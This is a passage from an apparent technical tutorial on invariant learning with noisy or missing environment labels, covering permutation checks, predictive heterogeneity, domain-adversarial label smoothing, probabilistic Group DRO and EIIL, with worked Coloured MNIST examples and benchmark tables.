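A larger difference is harmless if it arises only because an invariant feature is more common in one environment, as in the earlier split of Coloured MNIST by shape, but not if the labels depend on the outcome itself. To tell such cases apart, take a feature that you have good reason to consider a cause of the outcome, and compare two proportions across the environments:

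| Split | Share of positives among images with shape = 1 | Share of images with shape = 1 among positives |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 by shape | 75% and 75% | 87.5% and 56.25% |
| 70/30 by outcome | 87.5% and 56.25% | 75% and 75% |

If the feature predicts the outcome equally well in every environment, as in the top row, the outcome shares should stay as they are. If the feature is equally common among positives in every environment but its predictive value changes, as in the bottom row, the environments were selected on the outcome. Reweighting each environment to equal outcome shares then returns the middle column to 75%. If both proportions change, the mechanism behind the outcome may differ between environments, and reweighting may not help.

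Equal outcome shares across environments don't prove that the labels are safe, since a label can depend on the outcome and the inputs jointly. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of failures in truck air-pressure systems that had no environment labels, so they created environments by clustering the trucks by the residuals of a preliminary classifier. A residual is the difference between the outcome and the prediction, so these environments depend on the outcome by construction, whatever the shares are. It therefore helps to find out how the labels were made as well as to count outcomes.

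### The permutation check

The next check compares the given labels with random ones.

1. Train an ERM model on part of the data, ignoring the environment labels.
2. On held-out examples, compute the model's IRMv1 penalty, averaged over the environments, with the given labels.
3. Shuffle the labels among these examples, keeping the size of each environment the same, and compute the penalty again. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
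4. Count how often a shuffled penalty is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

Shuffling the environment labels takes little compute because the ERM model never used them and so doesn't need retraining. The examples must be held out because a network that has memorised its training data has almost no loss on those examples, and so almost no gradient.

On Coloured MNIST, ERM relies mainly on colour, so take the colour predictor from the last section, with log-odds of $\pm a$ and $a \approx 1.735$. For two environments of equal size, its penalty is $a^2 d^2 / 4$, where $d$ is the gap in colour agreement between them. The check therefore comes down to whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. With $n$ images per environment, shuffled labels give gaps that scatter around zero with a standard error of

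$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{n}} \approx \frac{0.505}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Images per environment | Standard error of the gap | A gap of 0.10, in standard errors | A gap of 0.01, in standard errors | Gap detected 80% of the time at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.003 | 31 | 3.1 | 0.009 |
| 2,500 | 0.010 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.028 |
| 250 | 0.032 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.089 |

With 25,000 images per environment, the true gap of 0.10 is easy to detect. The penalty with the real labels is 0.0075, nearly 1,000 times the average with shuffled labels. A gap of 0.01 is barely detectable. With 250 images, the standard error is about 0.03, so a gap of 0.10 is as hard to detect as a gap of 0.01 is with 25,000.

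Many datasets are closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) built two training environments of 1,640 images each from NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. Most of the animals are in forests or on grass, and most of the vehicles are on snow or beaches. This pattern holds for 97.6% of the images in one environment and 95.1% in the other. The gap, 2.4 percentage points before rounding, is about 3.7 standard errors, so it is detectable, but a fairly small amount of label noise would hide it.

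A low p-value doesn't mean that the labels are clean. If a clerical error swaps 45% of the labels in Coloured MNIST, the gap shrinks to 0.01, which a test with 25,000 images per environment can still usually detect. But by the formula in the last section, the penalty weight $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 1,860 for the objective to favour shape over colour, compared with 19 for correct labels. The size of the penalty is therefore worth checking as well as the p-value.

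A high p-value may mean that the labels are close to random, that they separate environments that share all their spurious relationships, that they merge environments that differ, or that there is too little data. The check also covers only features that the ERM model uses, so it can miss a difference in any other feature.

The IRMv1 penalty can also miss environment labels that depend on the outcome, as it did in the 70/30 split by outcome. A simple extra check is to compare the average predicted probability with the actual share of positives in each environment. In that split, the colour predictor's average is about 0.10 too low in one environment and about 0.10 too high in the other.

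### False alarms when the inputs differ

The permutation check can also raise false alarms. Suppose the outcome follows the same curve in two environments, but one environment covers the left end of the curve and the other covers the right, and the ERM model is a straight line. The line's errors then differ between the environments, so the penalty is positive even though the relationship is the same in both. A model that gives the correct probability for every input would avoid this, but real networks are rarely that well calibrated.

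Shuffling all the environment labels tests whether the environments differ in any way, including in their inputs. Invariance concerns only how the outcome depends on the features, so a test of it should swap environment labels only between examples with similar inputs.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, compared several ways of doing so in simulations with ten variables and five environments. The variables under test were the true causes of the outcome, so every rejection was a false alarm, and the intended rate was 5%. Grouping examples by their predicted outcome, with a fairly simple regression model, gave false alarms in 49% of runs when the true relationship was linear. A standard test that has to predict the environment from the inputs gave false alarms in every run, because when environments differ strongly, the inputs often identify the environment almost completely.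 Patel's preferred design, which uses a more flexible model, clusters the examples by their inputs and shuffles labels only within clusters, had a false-alarm rate between 6% and 9%.

But shuffling within clusters makes real violations harder to detect. When Patel added an effect of the outcome to the true causes, the flexible model detected the violation in 86% of runs without clusters but only 28% with them. Before training, it makes sense to run both versions. If the penalty stands out in both, the labels very probably separate different relationships. If it stands out only without clusters, the environments may differ only in their inputs, or the within-cluster test may lack power.

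Shuffling within clusters also requires clusters that contain more than one environment. If every image from one hospital looks different from every image from another, there are no similar examples to exchange. Patel points out that invariance is meaningful only for inputs that occur in both environments, so the limitation comes from the data as well as the test.

Another check, which takes more computation, is to train the invariant learner itself with shuffled labels. *Domain Generalization*, a 2021 survey of methods for transferring to new domains, recommends such experiments, with random groups in place of real ones, for methods that use domain labels, and cites an earlier study that ran one. *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) describes a test with images from several medical centres, in which two methods that rely on domain labels did worse at outlining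 structures in images from a new centre after the labels were shuffled. A drop like this means that the original labels were helping the learner. If accuracy in a held-out environment stays the same, the learner is probably getting little from them.

### How much heterogeneity a dataset contains

The permutation check tests whether the given labels separate anything, but it doesn't measure how much a better partition would separate. *Predictive Heterogeneity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure for this, based on how much prediction improves if each part of a dataset gets its own model.

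The definition starts from a family $\mathcal{V}$ of models that the analyst is willing to use, such as linear models or a particular neural network. Let $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average log loss that any model in the family reaches when it can use the inputs, and $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ the lowest it reaches without them. The usable information in the inputs is the difference:

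$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X).$$

Now divide the data into environments $E$, fit the best model separately in each, and average the results. This gives $I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y \mid E)$. *Predictive heterogeneity* is the largest increase that any allowed partition can achieve:

$$\mathcal{H}_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = \sup_E \; I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y \mid E) - I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y).$$

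It is never negative, and for a categorical outcome it is at most $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$, the loss that remains when a single model is used for all the data.

To find the best partition, Liu and colleagues give each example $K$ weights that add up to 1, which are its probabilities of belonging to each of $K$ environments. The search alternates between training one model per environment on the weighted examples and adjusting the weights by gradient descent, which moves examples towards the environment whose model predicts them best. For classification, an extra term in the objective favours a mixture of outcomes within each environment. Without it, the search could put all the positives in one environment and all the negatives in another, and a constant prediction would be perfect in each.

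The user has to choose the number of environments, $K$, in advance. Liu and colleagues suggest increasing it until the measured heterogeneity rises only slowly, or until two of the fitted models are nearly the same. In a simulation with four true subpopulations, using too few environments made predictions worse, though still better than ERM's, and using too many did little harm.

The resulting partitions were often easy to interpret:

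- **Crop yields:** The task was to predict yields from weather and location, without knowing the crop. The search divided the map into two parts that largely matched the areas where farmers grow wheat and rice.
- **Income:** In US census data, the two groups differed mainly in capital gains. The linear model for people with high capital gains relied mostly on that variable, while the model for the others also used sex and marital status.
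- **Waterbirds:** One group consisted mostly of birds on their usual background and the other of birds on the opposite background.
- **COVID-19 deaths:** Among 6,882 Brazilian patients, the search found three groups. Existing illnesses and low blood oxygen were the main predictors of death in two groups of older patients. In the third, which spanned a wider range of ages, symptoms such as fever, cough and vomiting were more important.

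Liu and colleagues also tested whether an invariant learner could use the partitions. They built a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour agreed with the outcome in 85% of the training images and in none of the test images. Because 20% of the outcomes were wrong, any predictor based on shape was limited to about 80% accuracy. IRM reached 72.7% test accuracy with the partition from the search, while ERM, which uses no partition, reached 40.6%. IRM scored only 25.9% with clusters based only on how the images looked, so using a partition that ignores the outcome can be worse than using no partition.

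You can check the given labels by comparing their gain with that of the best partition, but labels with a relatively small gain can still be enough for IRM to work. In Coloured MNIST, IRM works with the correct labels even though they capture just over 2% of the available heterogeneity. For a model that sees only colour, they add 0.010 nats, while the best partition, which separates the images where colour matches the outcome from those where it doesn't, adds 0.423.

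A high maximum can also come from noise rather than hidden structure. Without colour, the dataset is homogeneous, because shape agrees with the outcome 75% of the time everywhere. But a partition by whether shape matches the outcome still adds 0.562 nats, because it groups the examples by their random errors. In one linear special case, Liu and colleagues exclude partitions that exploit noise in this way, and homogeneous data then score zero. In general, the measure can't separate noise from hidden structure, so someone has to judge whether the groups make sense, as Liu and colleagues did with the crop map.

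### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Environments can differ because they contain different things or because the same things predict different outcomes. Ye and colleagues measure the two separately. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of two environments over the features $z$ that are not invariant. Some feature values occur in only one of the environments, and these form the set $\mathcal{S}$. The values that occur in both but have a different relation to the outcome form the set $\mathcal{T}$. *Diversity shift* is

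$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)| \, dz,$$

and *correlation shift* is

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)| \, dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Red and green are equally common in the two training environments of Coloured MNIST, so the diversity shift between them is zero. The correlation shift, computed on colour alone, is 0.10, the difference between the environments in how often colour agrees with the label.

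An invariance penalty addresses correlation shift, where the same features appear in every environment but their correlation with the outcome changes. If one environment contains only photographs and the other only sketches, there is no way to test whether a pencil line predicts the same outcome in both, because the photographs contain no pencil lines.

To estimate the two quantities, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict an example's environment from its input and outcome. They then estimate how densely each environment covers the network's internal features. Regions that are almost empty in one environment count towards diversity shift, and the remaining regions count towards correlation shift if the outcomes differ there. As a test, they varied the link between colour and class in Coloured MNIST. When its strength differed by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 between environments, the estimated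 correlation shift was 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0, which is somewhat low but in the right order.

They then applied the method to standard datasets, mostly comparing training with test environments. The table's last column follows from the definitions, which imply that correlation shift cannot exceed 1 minus diversity shift.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Largest possible correlation shift |
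|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles) | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
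| ImageNet-V2, compared with ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Most of the datasets have mainly one kind of shift. The zero for correlation shift in the camera-trap data means little, because the locations overlap so rarely that hardly any correlation shift could appear. The zero for Office-Home is more informative, because its styles share most of their features. For the tissue slides from different hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 with an error of 0.80. This estimate is above the theoretical maximum and too imprecise to use.

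Running the same comparison between the training environments shows whether their labels are informative. High diversity shift with little correlation shift suggests that the environments, though they look very different, give an invariance penalty little information for separating stable features from unstable ones. The outcome shares should be compared first, because the estimator gives each outcome equal weight in every environment. In a case like the split by shape, this weighting would make shape look unstable.

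### More environments or more data

The number of environments is a poor guide to how informative they are, as a simulation in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) illustrates. The simulated data had ten variables, of which one to three were causes of the outcome and the rest were effects. In the first environment, each effect had a randomly chosen relation to the outcome. The second environment had the same relations but new data. The third reversed the sign of each effect's relation to the outcome, so a variable that rose with the outcome in the first two environments fell as the outcome rose in the third. Each environment had 25, 50 or 100 observations.

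The method treats each variable as either a cause, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or an effect, with a separate coefficient in each. Adding the environment with reversed signs improved its ability to find exactly the right causes much more than adding the copy did. Three environments with 25 observations each worked better than the first two with 50 each, despite having 75 observations in total instead of 100. A model that pooled all the data gained little from either addition.

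When there was only one cause, the method rarely found it from the two identical environments, however much data they contained. With two or three causes, it could succeed from identical environments if there were enough observations. This is because the method assumes a specific linear model with Gaussian noise, under which causes and effects leave different patterns within a single environment. IRM makes no such assumptions, so it can use only the differences between environments.

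The copy helped a little in some cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this gain to their prior, which penalizes treating a variable as an effect more heavily when there are more environments. That part of the gain comes from how the method counts coefficients.

### Differences in the wrong feature

These checks can show that environments differ, but not that the difference lies in a spurious feature. Suppose two teams of annotators label the digits in Coloured MNIST, one more carefully than the other, and each team's images form one environment. Shape now agrees with the outcome 70% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while colour agrees 85% of the time in both. The outcome shares are the same in both environments. With 25,000 images per environment, the permutation check on a predictor that uses both features finds a difference of almost six standard errors.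 Correlation shift, computed on shape alone, is 0.10, the same as for colour under the original environment labels.

By these measures the labels are informative, but IRM would learn the wrong feature from them. Colour passes the invariance test and shape fails it, so an ideal IRM keeps colour and scores 10% in the usual test environment. The method of Ye and colleagues cannot detect this because it assumes that the invariant features have the same relation to the outcome everywhere. The crop data carry a similar risk because wheat and rice probably respond differently to the weather. An invariant learner given the two crops as environments might discard weather variables that matter for both.

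Repeating the permutation check with a model given only a trusted feature, such as photographs cropped to the animal, is a partial safeguard. If the penalty is still well above its values under shuffled environment labels, the environments probably differ in something the predictor should keep. Choosing that feature requires knowledge of the subject, because an unstable shape and an unstable colour look the same in the data.

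## Training with noisy or uncertain labels

Labels can pass these checks and still contain mistakes. A hospital may record the wrong scanner for some images, and a photograph taken on a shore may show as much land as water. If most labels are right, discarding all of them wastes information, so several methods keep the labels but rely less on each one.

### Wrong environments and wrong outcomes

Recent research on "label noise" often concerns wrong outcomes rather than wrong environment labels. Coloured MNIST includes wrong outcomes by design, but at the same rate in every environment, so the relationship between shape and outcome stays invariant. Wrong environment labels don't change the outcomes, but they make the environments harder to compare.

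A method can be robust to wrong outcomes and still depend on correct group labels. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their method against wrong outcomes, including errors confined to minority groups, but the method needs a validation set with correct outcomes and group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports little loss of worst-group accuracy with up to 40% of outcomes flipped, but the flips were only in the data without group labels. It recommends spending the annotation budget on the quality of the group-labelled set. The two problems can be hard to tell apart in practice because, according to *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025), examples with wrong outcomes and examples from a different domain look similar in both their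 features and their losses.

### Domain-adversarial training

Much of the work on noisy environment labels concerns *domain-adversarial training*, which has three parts. An encoder $\Phi$ turns the input into features, a classifier $w$ predicts the outcome from them, and a discriminator $h$ predicts the environment from the same features. The discriminator learns to tell the environments apart, while the encoder learns features that help the classifier and make the discriminator fail. With $M$ environments, the objective is

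$$\min_{\Phi, w} \max_{h} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} R^i(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim i}\left[\log h_i(\Phi(x))\right],$$

where $h_i$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to environment $i$. The standard version is called DANN.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) cites this approach alongside IRM as a way to capture only invariant features, but the two kinds of invariance differ. Domain-adversarial training tries to give the features the same distribution in every environment, so that they do not reveal where an example came from, whereas IRM requires the outcome to depend on the features in the same way everywhere. In Coloured MNIST, red and green are equally common in both training environments, so a discriminator cannot tell the environments apart by colour alone. The adversarial term therefore does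 not penalise colour, which IRM is supposed to remove. In the 70/30 split by shape, the adversarial term penalises shape because it reveals the environment, although its relation to the outcome is stable and IRM would accept it.

### Environment label smoothing

An ordinary discriminator has to assign each example entirely to its recorded environment, even if the example would fit another equally well. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed *environment label smoothing*, which softens the training target by giving the recorded environment a weight of $\gamma$ and each of the other $M-1$ environments a weight of $(1-\gamma)/(M-1)$. With three environments and $\gamma = 0.8$, the target is 0.8 for the recorded environment and 0.1 for each of the other two.

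For two environments and an ideal discriminator, smoothing has the same effect as replacing each environment with a mixture of a share $\gamma$ of itself and $1-\gamma$ of the other. This can stabilise training because, without smoothing, the discriminator perfectly separates environments that share no feature values, and the encoder gets no gradient, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Mixing makes the environments overlap, which restores the gradient.

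At $\gamma = 1/2$ the two mixtures are identical, so the adversarial term has no effect on the encoder and training reduces to ERM. With $M$ environments, the same happens at $\gamma = 1/M$.

Now suppose that each label is wrong with probability $r$, regardless of the example (Zhang and colleagues write $e$ for this rate). The average weight that the smoothed target puts on the true environment is

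$$(1-r)\gamma + r(1-\gamma) = \gamma(1-2r) + r.$$

Let $\gamma^*$ be the best smoothing value without noise. Setting the average weight equal to $\gamma^*$ gives the value that cancels the noise:

$$\gamma = \frac{\gamma^* - r}{1-2r}.$$

| Noise rate $r$ | Cancelling $\gamma$ if $\gamma^* = 0.8$ | Cancelling $\gamma$ if $\gamma^* = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
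| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The cancelling value rises with the noise, so noisier labels need less smoothing. Random errors already mix the environments, just as smoothing does. Once $r$ exceeds $1-\gamma^*$, the value is above 1, and no ordinary smoothing cancels the noise. The best values Zhang and colleagues found fit this pattern. VLCS, a benchmark whose environments look so alike that it is often unclear which one an image belongs to, needed less smoothing than PACS, whose styles are easy to tell apart.

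The formula describes averages, but a real discriminator can also memorise individual wrong labels. Smoothing may help with this by keeping the discriminator from becoming too confident, even when the formula gives zero as the best amount of smoothing.

### The PACS experiment

Zhang and colleagues corrupted the environment labels of PACS, then tested on photographs after training on the other three styles. Smoothing improved DANN's accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct, but by more than 5 points when only 20% of them were. It also helped by a large margin when they divided the training data into random environments.

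But labels that are 20% correct are hardly more informative than random ones here. With three styles, random labels would be right a third of the time. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other two styles, the labels retain only about 4% of the information in correct ones. Smoothing therefore can't have helped much by making better use of the labels. It more likely limited the damage from a discriminator that was fitting noise.

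Some of this robustness may therefore come from ignoring the labels. With correct labels and photographs as the test set, ERM reached 97.6%, DANN with smoothing 97.1% and DANN without it 96.3%, so smoothing moved DANN closer to ERM. Zhang and colleagues also tried lowering $\gamma$ gradually from 1 to $1/M$, which switches off the adversarial term by the end of training. This worked at least as well as a carefully tuned fixed value.

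Ignoring the labels doesn't explain every result, though. On CivilComments, a benchmark of toxic online comments, worst-group accuracy was 56.0% for ERM, 61.7% for DANN and 66.0% for DANN with smoothing. If smoothing had only made DANN behave more like ERM, it would have lowered this accuracy.

### Flipping group labels on purpose

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) studies two simpler ways to use group labels. *Downsampling* discards examples from the large groups until all groups are the same size, and *upweighting* gives the small groups more weight in the loss. As in Group DRO, each group is a combination of an outcome and a value of the spurious attribute.

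A few wrong labels can do a lot of damage when the minority groups are small. Suppose two minority groups each have 2% of the data and two majority groups each have 48%. If 10% of the attribute labels are flipped at random, each minority group keeps 1.8% of the data and receives 4.8% from a majority group, so nearly three quarters of its examples are mislabeled. Stromberg and colleagues' formula gives each true minority group only 6.9% of the data after downsampling, instead of the intended 25%. They prove that in a simplified model the worst-group accuracy of both methods falls steadily as the noise increases, and matches that of ERM when half of the labels are wrong.

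In their experiments, they retrained only the last layer of a network. The table shows worst-group accuracy after downsampling. The last row shows their own method, which ignores the given labels and treats the examples that a heavily regularised first model misclassifies as the minority group.

| Attribute labels flipped | CelebA | Coloured MNIST variant | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
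| 5% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| 20% | 78.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Labels ignored | 83.5% | 94.1% | 92.5% |

Noise made no difference on Waterbirds because the retraining data already had equal numbers of each background for each type of bird, so a flat curve like this one is not evidence that a method tolerates noise. On CelebA, the hair-colour task, ignoring the labels scored 2.6 points lower than using them when they were all correct, but did better at 10% noise. Even labels with 20% noise gave far better results than plain retraining with no correction, which reached only 44.3%.

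Stromberg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the labels is safest if there is any concern about noise. That advice depends on a small set of correct group labels, which they used to tune every method.

### Probabilistic group membership

Random flips treat every label as equally doubtful, but a photograph of a shore is more ambiguous than one of the open sea. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, adapted Group DRO so that an example can belong partly to several groups. Let $q_{ig}$ be the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and let $\tilde n_g = \sum_i q_{ig}$ be the effective size of the group. The method solves

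$$\min_f \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_{i} q_{ig}\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}.$$

The second term, with a constant $C$ that the user chooses, gives extra weight to small groups, where overfitting is more likely. The method treats the outcome label as certain, so a waterbird can belong partly to "waterbird on land" and partly to "waterbird on water" but not to any landbird group. If every probability is 0 or 1, the method reduces to Group DRO with the same size adjustment.

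The probabilities come from a second classifier, which learns to predict the environment from the input using a small set of examples with correct group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, a requirement this approach avoids. Ghosal and Li also tried a semi-supervised classifier, which adds unlabelled examples, and a zero-shot version that needs no group labels. In each case they compared the probabilities with hard labels, meaning the classifier's most likely group. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

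| Source of the predictions | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, full validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Supervised, 5% of validation set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Semi-supervised, full validation set | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Semi-supervised, 5% of validation set | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
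| Zero-shot | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Soft membership was better in nine of the ten comparisons and equal in the other. Group DRO with the dataset's own group labels on all the training data reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. The best soft results were slightly higher, but by less than the variation between runs. The advantage was larger on CivilComments, 73.6% against 69.1%.

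Soft membership helps because the loss of a group can be recovered exactly without knowing who belongs to it, as long as the probabilities are right:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[P(g \mid x, y)\, \ell\right]}{P(g)}.$$

If 100 photographs of waterbirds each have a 20% chance of having a land background, hard labels put all 100 in the water group, so the land group, which is already small, loses about 20 photographs. Soft labels give the land group a total weight equal to 20 photographs.

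*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) had already used soft group assignments, based on a similar identity, to enforce fairness constraints, although Ghosal and Li believed they were the first to replace hard groups with probabilities. The 2020 paper estimates the probabilities from an extra dataset with both the noisy and the true groups. It also describes a more cautious method that enforces the constraints for every distribution close enough to the noisy group's, but notes that this may be too conservative.

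The identity requires probabilities based on both the input and the outcome. Ghosal and Li's classifier uses only the input, and they adjust how often each group appears in training, which can distort its probabilities. Their results show that such estimates can still be useful, but not that the estimated group losses are correct.

### What carries over to invariance penalties

Smoothing every environment label by the same amount does not help IRMv1 cope with noisy environment labels. In Coloured MNIST, the rate at which colour agrees with the class label differs by 0.10 between environments. Random swaps of the environment labels narrow this gap, and smoothing multiplies the remaining gap by $2\gamma - 1$. With 20% of the environment labels swapped, smoothing at $\gamma = 0.8$ raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ at which IRMv1 prefers shape to colour from 52 to about 143.

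If the noise rate is known, the mixing can be reversed instead. For two environments of equal size, with observed risks $\tilde R^1$ and $\tilde R^2$, the true risk in the first is

$$R^1 = \frac{(1-r)\tilde R^1 - r \tilde R^2}{1-2r}.$$

This is the cancelling formula for $\gamma^* = 1$, with a $\gamma$ above 1. It restores the gap to 0.10 on average, so $\lambda$ doesn't have to increase. It also magnifies the sampling error by the same factor, so it can't recover the information lost to the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues considered only values of $\gamma$ up to 1.

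Probabilistic membership carries over more directly, because the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is an average over examples, like the group loss. However, the result depends heavily on what information the probabilities use. In Coloured MNIST, correct probabilities based on the image and outcome together would restore the full gap of 0.10. The best probabilities based on the image alone would give a gap of only about 0.015, because the images barely differ between the environments. But if probabilities that use the outcome are badly estimated, they could make the environments depend on the outcome and violate preservation.

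In *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested soft memberships with a variant of IRMv1 that penalises the absolute value of the gradient instead of its square. One task was to predict house prices, with decade of construction as the environment and newer houses as the test set.

| Memberships | Mean squared error, all test houses | Mean squared error, worst test environment |
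|---|---|---|
| True decade | 0.473 | 0.619 |
| Half true decade, half uniform | 0.469 | 0.610 |
| Uniform | 0.693 | 0.886 |
| Shuffled between houses | 0.790 | 1.051 |

Softening the labels by half did no harm, but removing their information did. Ordinary training (ERM) had an error of 0.466 in a separate set of runs, so the true decades brought no clear benefit and the uninformative memberships did much worse. In theory, uniform memberships should lead back to ERM, because they make all the environments identical and the best pooled predictor then has no penalty, so the poor result may reflect the training procedure. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income, accuracy was about 84% whether memberships were true, uniform or shuffled.

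Wang and colleagues did not test individual wrong labels at a known rate, or memberships that reflect how ambiguous each example is. They also corrupted the memberships independently of the outcome, as Zhang and colleagues and Stromberg and colleagues did with their labels. Errors that depend on the outcome could have different effects. In the 70/30 split of Coloured MNIST by outcome, smoothing with $\gamma = 0.8$ would change the shares of positives among images with shape = 1 from 87.5% and 56% to 83% and 65%. This would weaken the false evidence against shape but add no evidence against colour.

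## Inferring environments from the errors of a first model

If a dataset has no environment labels, or labels too poor to repair, environments can be inferred from the mistakes of an ordinary model. A model trained on Waterbirds relies partly on the background, so it tends to misclassify birds on unusual backgrounds. Putting the images it gets wrong in one environment and those it gets right in another roughly separates images where the background is misleading from those where it is helpful, without requiring background labels. This works only if the first model, called the *reference model*, learns the spurious feature.

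### How EIIL builds environments

The best-known method of this kind is *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), from Creager and colleagues. It has four steps.

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ on the pooled data, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, starting from random values. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent until the reference model's invariance penalty is as large as possible.
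3. Draw each example's environment from its final probabilities.
4. Train a new model from scratch on these environments with an invariant learner such as IRM, or with Group DRO.

With $N$ training examples, the risk in environment $e$ and the objective of the search are

$$R^e_q(\Phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_e \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e_q(w \cdot \tilde\Phi) \right\rVert.$$

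EIIL keeps the model fixed and searches for the environments that give it the largest penalty, whereas IRMv1 searches for a model with a small penalty on fixed environments.

For a yes-or-no outcome and two environments, the search has an exact solution. Code the outcome as $y_i = \pm 1$ and let $s_i$ be the log-odds that the reference model predicts. With cross-entropy loss, example $i$ contributes

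$$g_i = -\frac{y_i s_i}{1 + e^{y_i s_i}}$$

to the gradient, which is negative if the prediction is right and positive if it is wrong. Contributions of opposite sign cancel within an environment, so the objective is largest when one environment holds all the correct predictions and the other all the errors. In this setting, the 10,000 steps of gradient ascent that Creager and colleagues ran on Coloured MNIST are a slow way of splitting the data by the reference model's errors.

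This also explains why the reference model must not fit its training data too well. A network that has memorised every example makes no errors, so all the contributions have the same sign, every split gives the same total, and the search has no basis for choosing between splits. On Waterbirds, where fully trained ERM reaches 100% training accuracy, Creager and colleagues got better results from a reference model trained for one pass through the data. They suspect that networks learn to use backgrounds early in training, when performance differs most between groups.

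### Why the hand-made environments are not the most informative

Let $z$ be a yes-or-no spurious feature. Proposition 1 of Creager and colleagues concerns a reference model that uses only $z$. The partition that violates the invariance condition most strongly for this model is

$$e_1 = \{\text{examples with } y = z\}, \qquad e_2 = \{\text{examples with } y \ne z\}.$$

The proof measures the violation by the *sufficiency gap*, which is the difference in average outcome between the two environments among examples with the same prediction, averaged over all predictions. In Coloured MNIST, the outcome is positive for 80% of red images in the first training environment and 90% in the second, which gives a gap of 0.1. If one environment instead contains the images whose colour matches the outcome and the other contains the rest, red images are always positive in the first and never in the second,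 so the gap is 1, its maximum.

The next table compares four ways of dividing the pooled Coloured MNIST data. The penalty is the average squared IRMv1 gradient for the colour predictor used in the earlier calculations.

| Partition | Colour agrees with outcome | Shape agrees with outcome | Share of positives | Sufficiency gap for colour | Penalty on colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% | 50% and 50% | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
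| Colour right or wrong | 100% and 0% | 75% and 75% | 50% and 50% | 1 | 1.12 |
| By outcome | 85% and 85% | 75% and 75% | 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Shape right or wrong | 85% and 85% | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the data by whether colour agrees with the outcome makes the penalty on colour about 150 times as large as it is with the hand-made environments. The split does not affect shape, because the two kinds of flip are independent. The penalty is hardly needed, because IRM gives each environment equal weight. With equal weights, colour agrees with the outcome exactly half the time, so it has no predictive value even at $\lambda = 0$. Simple reweighting can therefore also make good use of such a partition.

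### Results on four datasets

| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | Same learner with given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
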